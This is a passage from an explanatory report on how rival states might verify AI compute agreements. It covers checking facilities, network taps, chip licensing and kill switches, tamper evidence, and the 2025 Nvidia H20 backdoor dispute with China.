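A Prover might be able to fabricate results that pass when the cluster re-runs the work, and designing tests to catch such forgeries is another open problem. Re-running declared work also cannot reveal work that the Prover did not declare, so Baker and colleagues pair this method with power sensors.

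Harack and colleagues propose putting the checking facility in a neutral country, under both sides' joint control. Each side could inspect the checking software before it ran, but could keep some of its own tests secret. The Prover's data would never leave the building, and each side might reserve the right to wipe or destroy all the memory there in an emergency.

If software could not settle a case, human assessors could examine the data and give a yes-or-no answer, perhaps by raising a flag visible from far away. But the assessors would remember what they saw, so in the most sensitive cases they might have to live in isolation for years, which Harack and colleagues consider unworkable in most situations.

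Construction could start now, but nobody has publicly shown how to make such a facility secure enough. Harack and colleagues write that no civilian AI data center is believed to be safe from a serious attack by a cyber-capable state, and giving a rival access to the building makes securing it harder. A small checking facility could stay disconnected from all networks, but then each side would need another way to confirm that nobody had tampered with the monitoring equipment inside. Much of Harack and colleagues' plan for regulating data centers depends on solving this.

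### Doing without a chip that both sides trust

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya argues that rival states do not need a chip that both trust. Each side would rely on its own simple devices and check what the other side's devices send out. Cankaya published the paper, a MIRI working draft, to invite corrections.

For example, the Verifier could make a tap and install it in the Prover's data center. An optical splitter, a passive part that both sides can examine, gives the Prover a copy of everything the tap sends. The Prover computes the same hashes, so it can see whether the tap has sent anything extra. The signal then passes through the Prover's own equipment, which converts the light to electricity and back to remove anything hidden in the light itself. A second splitter lets the Verifier confirm that its hashes came through unchanged.

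Re-running AI work requires a fast chip, but neither side has to trust it. A small device that one side trusts gives the fast chip the inputs but not the Prover's claimed result, then compares that result with the chip's. This prevents a trojan in the fast chip from simply returning the claimed result. Each side would run its own version of this check.

Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and to be ready within weeks or months. Nobody has built the whole system. It would need cameras, sensors or guards to constantly monitor who enters the data center and what they touch. Each side would distrust any processor it had not made at home. That rules out states with no chip industry, though the most security-critical devices are simple enough that an old factory might be able to make them.

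Zero-knowledge proofs, which confirm a computation without revealing its private data, could later replace some of this equipment. Cankaya calculates that, for a fleet of 200,000 GPUs answering 17 billion requests a day with a 13-billion-parameter model, ten GPUs could produce about 1,100 proofs a day. If every proof passed, the Verifier could be 95% confident that no more than 0.28% of that day's answers were false reports. That could still leave about 48 million false reports. A valid proof also shows only that the declared model produced the answer, not that the request was permitted.

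A reader of the draft objected that both sides would still need chip tracking they could trust. Taps cannot monitor a data center that the Verifier doesn't know about. Cankaya agreed that this was very important but left it out of the draft as a problem with mostly political solutions. Tracking chips does not require trusting their circuits, so the objection does not refute Cankaya's main claim. But the system covers only the chips that inspectors have already found.

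Some tracking methods are close to ready. Avellar and Grunewald think their checks on where exported chips are, who uses them and for what could also help monitor a future international agreement. But while an exporter can make such checks a condition of sale, it has no such leverage over a rival that makes its own chips.

Other readers questioned whether random checks would deter cheating. Cankaya reasons that the checks need not stop every attempt, because a state that wants to appear compliant cannot risk being caught even once. These readers replied that software that classifies AI uses would raise many false alarms, and a cheating state could dismiss a real violation as another false alarm. If the software screened a million jobs a day and wrongly flagged 0.1% of them, inspectors would have to explain 1,000 false alarms a day. The draft notes this risk and calls for an agreed procedure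 to tell errors from cheating, but does not yet supply one.

The critics also doubted that the Prover's work could be repeated exactly. Cankaya answered that common software for running finished models already gives identical results under fixed conditions, and one critic accepted this. Training is harder to repeat exactly, and Cankaya suggests starting with finished models and auditing newly trained ones afterward.

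### What exists so far

Most of the individual parts exist in some form, but no two rival states have tested a complete system.

| Approach | Already in use or tested | Still on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Joint manufacturing | Inspection of older chips by taking them apart | A way to watch a leading factory without exposing its secrets |
| FlexHEG | Secure processors in other products, such as payment terminals | A version for AI chips that can withstand attack by a state |
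| Network taps | Commercial taps that monitor stock exchanges and company networks | Taps that both states accept, and reliable analysis of the traffic |
| Power sensors | Ordinary power meters | Accurate predictions of what each declared job should use |
| Shared data center | Exact re-running of some finished models | A building that both states have secured |
| Cankaya's system | Optical splitters and other standard parts | The assembled system |

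Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical checks until research makes substantial progress. They found little or no work under way on most of the specific problems as of early 2025. FlexHEG research received $4.1 million in grants in 2024, and funders announced a further $2 million to $10 million for hardware mechanisms in 2025.

Companies have begun to work on the equipment. In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, tomsmilton urges the British government to join existing projects before starting its own. The writer runs Amodo, a Sheffield company that works on AI verification, and acknowledges the commercial interest.

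Baker and colleagues recommend building pilot versions and having intelligence agencies or entrants in an international competition try to break them before anyone mass-produces the equipment. Cankaya points out that a cheating state could also build a replica of the system, practice attacks on it in private, and then use only those that worked reliably.

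## Where do security needs and treaty needs part?

A buyer checks chips to protect its own systems, while a Verifier checks them to find out whether a rival is keeping an agreement. Both want proof that every chip is exactly as designed, but neither can get it for a leading-edge accelerator. They can accept different substitutes for that proof, because they face different kinds of cheating and have different secrets to protect.

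### When the owner is a suspect

A buyer mainly suspects the companies that handled the chip before delivery. After delivery, the buyer owns the chip and wants to protect it. Under a compute agreement, the owner is the Prover, who may want to tamper with the chip and would have years to try. A company that rents accelerators falls between these two cases, because the cloud provider keeps the machines.

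Ansari sorts those who might attack a chip's built-in controls into three tiers:

| Attacker | Likely methods | What protection has to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Company avoiding fees or reporting rules | Altered firmware, disguised work | Make cheating cost more than complying |
| Well-funded group outside government | Physical attacks on selected chips | Make cheating cost more than complying |
| State | Laboratory work on individual chips, or changes during design and manufacturing | Leave evidence that inspectors can find |

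Nvidia did not design the H100's security features to stop sophisticated physical attacks, so they offer little protection beyond the first tier. A defense ministry can partly make up for that by locking the room, but a Verifier cannot do this when the Prover owns the room.

Harack and colleagues describe a partial remedy. The Verifier sends each important device a challenge every few seconds, and the device signs a reply with its secret key. If the Prover takes a device offline to alter it, the replies stop. This works only if the Prover has not copied the key, so inspectors might also have to follow the device through manufacturing and watch its installation.

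### One altered chip or thousands

One altered chip can be enough to leak a buyer's secrets, but a large violation of a compute agreement would probably involve thousands of chips. Random sampling is therefore much more useful for checking compliance with the agreement. Opening about 300 randomly chosen chips will probably expose tampering with 1% of a large stock, but will almost certainly miss a single altered chip. Missing one chip matters little under an agreement that limits large training runs, because one chip can't do much training.

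Harack and colleagues warn of an exception. When a group of chips shares unencrypted data, a single altered chip may be enough. The same problem could arise in a treaty's own checking equipment. A trojan in one computer at a jointly controlled facility might leak the Prover's models or let through work that breaks the rules.

An agreement could therefore apply two standards. Inspectors could accept some uncertainty about the millions of accelerators they count, but the verification devices would need at least as much scrutiny as a defense ministry gives its most sensitive chips. These devices would be far fewer and could be simpler. Harack and colleagues expect chips built for inspection after manufacturing to perform worse than leading chips. That would be a serious drawback in an accelerator, but much less of one in a device that only records traffic.

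### Showing the evidence to a rival

A company that designs its own chips can privately compare them with the layout and decide whom to tell if it finds something wrong. But a Prover has to convince a rival, who might use the same evidence to copy the chip or plan an attack on it.

Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff. It is worst when a check exposes sensitive information that the agreement doesn't require. Its severity also depends on what the other side's spies already know. If they already know everything an inspection would reveal, the Prover loses no further secrecy by allowing it.

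The tradeoff has obstructed arms control before. Saddam Hussein kept obstructing UN inspectors in Iraq because he worried that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security forces to attack his regime. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification system, partly because inspectors would have to collect information about civilian biotechnology companies, possibly including trade secrets.

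A buyer can keep a private list of where its AI chips are. A Verifier would want to see that list, but a military that depends on the chips might regard it as a list of targets. Harack and colleagues suggest that a state could instead take public responsibility for a chip without giving its location, and accept inspections on demand to support its claims. Inspectors would still have to examine the chip somewhere, so the two sides would need a way to arrange this without revealing the site.

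### Preventing harm or finding out about it

Tamper-resistant hardware is hard to alter, while tamper-evident hardware is hard to alter without leaving a trace. A buyer with secrets to protect needs tamper resistance, because discovering a leak later does not undo it. Ansari argues that tamper evidence is the right standard for a treaty, as it is for the IAEA, because a state that expects to be caught may decide not to cheat.

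A simple calculation shows when that would work. Suppose a state gains *G* if it cheats successfully and loses *L* if inspectors catch it. If *p* is the probability of being caught, cheating has a negative expected value when

*p* > *G* / (*G* + *L*).

A 20% chance of detection is enough to deter a state that would lose four times as much by being caught as it would gain by cheating undetected, but the chance must be above 80% if the gain would be four times the loss. A state that expects a decisive military advantage from AI might value that gain so highly that even good tamper evidence might not deter it.

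In past treaties, states have demanded stronger verification when more was at stake. Harack and colleagues note that governments would not agree to the Chemical Weapons Convention until they had worked out how to verify compliance, which took decades. Governments accepted the Biological Weapons Convention without a verification system, partly because the great powers thought secret violations were unlikely to seriously threaten their security.

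Deterrence helps a chip buyer less than it helps a party to a treaty. Harack and colleagues observe that cyberattacks are common partly because victims often cannot tell who attacked them, so attackers have little punishment to fear. A buyer who finds a trojan in a chip has a similar problem, because any of several companies might have put it there. Under a treaty, the Prover is responsible for its declared chips, but it could still blame a foreign supplier for a trojan.

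Evidence also has to arrive in time. Nuclear inspectors time their visits partly by how quickly a state could build a bomb. If a forbidden training run took three months and inspectors came once a year, they might find the evidence nine months after the run ended. Ansari acknowledges that people can copy a trained model without the physical constraints that apply to nuclear material. Seizing the chips then would not get rid of the model. An agreement on training would therefore need frequent inspections or continuous monitoring, even if the chips recorded tampering perfectly.

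### Who holds the keys

A security-conscious buyer wants to decide what firmware its chips run, but the maker usually holds the key that approves firmware. Under a treaty, neither side could safely hold that key alone. The Prover could approve firmware that hides violations, and the Verifier could approve firmware that spies on the Prover or stops its chips.

Some proposals would let an outside authority stop a chip. Ansari describes a design in which thousands of small circuits spread across the chip each control an essential piece of its logic. Each circuit has an allowance that runs down as the chip works, and the chip fails unless it receives a new signed license in time. Ten thousand such circuits, at 40,000 transistors each, would take up about 0.5% of an H100's transistors. RAND, a research organization, describes a less drastic scheme in which a chip slows to 1% of its normal performance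 when its license expires.

These licensing controls would let an authority enforce an agreement or an export rule after chips are sold. If chips turned up in the wrong country, the authority could stop renewing their licenses. With a 30-day license, a state that broke the agreement could keep computing for up to 30 days. A one-day license would shorten that to a day, but then a day's outage at the authority could stop every chip that relied on it.

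Sharing the authority among several governments also creates problems. If every government has to approve each renewal, any one of them can stop everyone's chips by refusing. If every government has to approve a shutdown, a state caught cheating can veto it. Majority voting avoids both problems, but a state with few allies might fear that the others would combine against it. Ansari rates shared cryptographic control as speculative. Nobody has built a prototype, and designers have not decided who would manage the keys or what would happen if a government failed to respond.

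States that import chips have the most reason to object, since a few chip-producing countries, above all the United States, would control the mechanism. The IAEA, by comparison, can't switch off a nuclear plant remotely. The FlexHEG designers concede that fully automatic checks on the device are unlikely to be feasible, partly because states would see them as violating their sovereignty.

### The H20 affair

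In the summer of 2025, this disagreement became a public dispute over Nvidia's H20, a chip it had designed for China to comply with US export limits. The Trump administration blocked its sale in April and lifted the block in July. Nvidia ordered 300,000 H20 chipsets from TSMC that month, according to a Reuters report cited in DW's *网信办约谈后 英伟达：芯片没有“后门”漏洞*.

Meanwhile, American politicians were looking for ways to track exported chips. Members of Congress had introduced the Chip Security Act in May, and in July the administration's AI Action Plan recommended exploring "new and existing location verification features" to keep advanced chips out of countries of concern. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) quotes the plan alongside a July 21 warning from China's Ministry of State Security that some foreign chips might contain deliberate backdoors that let their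 makers control devices remotely.

On July 31, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain the "backdoor safety risks" of the H20 and submit supporting materials. In its statement, the regulator cited the American lawmakers' call for tracking. It also said that, according to unnamed American AI experts, Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. The statement did not cite any test of an H20 or identify a specific flaw.

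Nvidia denied the allegation the same day. It said its chips had no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them" (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*). That was very hard to prove. Harack and colleagues point out that it is usually much easier to show that something exists than that it doesn't. Nvidia could have offered its design files, but these are among its most valuable secrets and would not have shown what TSMC actually manufactured.

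Even a convincing inspection would have covered only the chips as they were at the time. Nvidia signs the firmware for its GPUs, so it could add functions later in an update. A Chinese buyer would have to trust both Nvidia's present intentions and its ability to resist a future order from the US government.

The summons was not itself a penalty. Geopolitechs put the maximum company fine for the violations it considered at 500,000 yuan, a trivial sum for Nvidia. A formal security review was the greater threat. If the H20 had failed one, as Micron's products did in 2023, operators of critical infrastructure would have had to stop buying it. China had not opened such a review at that point.

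#### Nvidia's case against kill switches

In August, Nvidia answered both governments in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a post by its chief security officer, David Reber Jr. It argues that a built-in off-switch would be a single point of failure and "a permanent flaw beyond user control". Hospitals, air-traffic systems and other essential services use Nvidia's GPUs, so criminals or a hostile state could do great damage if they gained control of the switch. The post compares the switch to a remote control that a car dealer keeps for the customer's parking brake.

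Reber's historical example is the Clipper chip, which the NSA introduced in 1993. It encrypted communications but gave the US government a way to obtain the keys. Researchers found fundamental flaws in it, and the government's access undermined users' confidence.

The comparison is fair for any mechanism that relies on a few central keys. It fits less well for a simple location check, which does not read the customer's data or stop the chip. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to oppose both, since Chinese customers would be less likely to buy chips that Washington could track or disable. The bill's supporters said it did not call for kill switches, but Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* quotes a press report that the bill could still allow them.

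Nvidia did accept one kind of monitoring, done by software that the customer controls and has agreed to use. The post rejects the "find my phone" feature as a model for a kill switch because that feature is optional and the user controls it.

#### What followed

Nvidia's denial did not restore confidence in China. *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors* reports that Nvidia and AMD got a cool welcome when they were allowed to resume sales, and that the Chinese government was wary of American control over its supply of advanced GPUs. In November 2025, China reportedly ordered new state-funded data centers to use only domestic AI chips. That order also helped Chinese chipmakers, so it is weak evidence that officials believed the H20 had a backdoor.

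The United States loosened some limits on sales and tightened monitoring. It replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case licensing for exports of the more powerful H200 chip to China, according to Introl's *Data Centers as Grid Stabilizers*. In May 2026, Nvidia made its Fleet Intelligence monitoring software, which checks the integrity of GPUs, generally available for free, Converge Digest reported in *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026).

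On November 19, 2026, new US rules on remote access began requiring exporters to get a license to ship advanced accelerators to any data center that supplies large amounts of computing to companies in countries barred from buying the chips. Eleven days later, Nvidia announced that cloud providers outside the United States that rent out its data center GPUs would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers* explains that the software lets operators verify the identity and location of their GPUs for audits by BIS, the US export control agency. Nvidia will also send inspectors to the sites, according to *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026).

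This meets only part of the standard that Nvidia set in August 2025. The operators know about the software, but it is no longer optional for these companies. It is far from a kill switch, since TechPowerUp describes it as a way to verify chips and does not mention disabling them. A foreign government could still object that an American company now collects evidence for an American agency about data centers on that government's territory.

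American officials saw the proposed location check as a safeguard against smuggling, while Chinese officials saw it as a possible channel for surveillance and remote control. Neither view depended on the chips containing a trojan. A treaty mechanism can therefore work exactly as designed and still be unacceptable to one side because of who controls it.

### Where the needs coincide

Buyers and Verifiers both need genuine parts. A counterfeit may fail in the buyer's server, and it may also hide that the real chip has gone elsewhere. Buyers and Verifiers can both use serial numbers, certified keys and simple physical marks. Harack and colleagues mention glitter in adhesive, which forms a random pattern that inspectors can photograph and compare later. Nobody can read the pattern over the internet, so it would suit a registry that inspectors update only occasionally.

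Open designs also help both groups. FlexHEG's designers recommend OpenTitan or Caliptra for the processor that would monitor an AI chip, so outsiders could examine the logic that enforces the rules. A cloud company that uses one of these designs as a root of trust benefits from the same openness. Such parts are easier to publish than the accelerator, whose design gives its maker a commercial advantage.

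Security and treaty needs also overlap in network monitoring. In July 2025, the Chinese ministry recommended domestic chips for sensitive work and told organizations to check device logs and watch for abnormal network traffic. A treaty's network taps would likewise be used to detect unexplained data leaving a cluster. But a buyer would keep the full traffic records to itself, while a Prover would have to give its rival at least some evidence from them.

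### Would treaty checks make data centers safer?

There is a good argument that treaty verification would also improve security. The plans by Harack and colleagues require inspectors to examine the hardware and monitor it continuously, with strong security throughout. It would be harder to steal a model from a data center where every cable to the outside is known and monitored. Harack and colleagues also suggest running two checking systems in parallel, one based on the chips' confidential computing features and the other on separate network equipment, so that a flaw in one would not automatically defeat the other.

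Each verification system would bring its own devices, keys and software updates, and a rival's experts would have to examine them. A network recorder might leak data, and a poorly protected off-switch could shut down a whole data center. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy raised a similar objection to the Chip Security Act, warning that mandatory location features could give attackers a new way in.

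The balance probably depends on what the added equipment can do. A passive recorder outside the chip can't issue commands, and the Prover can limit what it transmits. A control built into every accelerator is harder to inspect or remove, and one stolen key might affect the whole fleet. For a state worried about sabotage, the recorder is the safer choice, even though it provides no immediate way to stop a violation.

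States can also reduce what inspections expose by planning ahead. Harack and colleagues advise building AI data centers away from other sensitive equipment, such as advanced military hardware. This is relatively easy before construction starts, but it would not help with data centers that already share a site with something secret.
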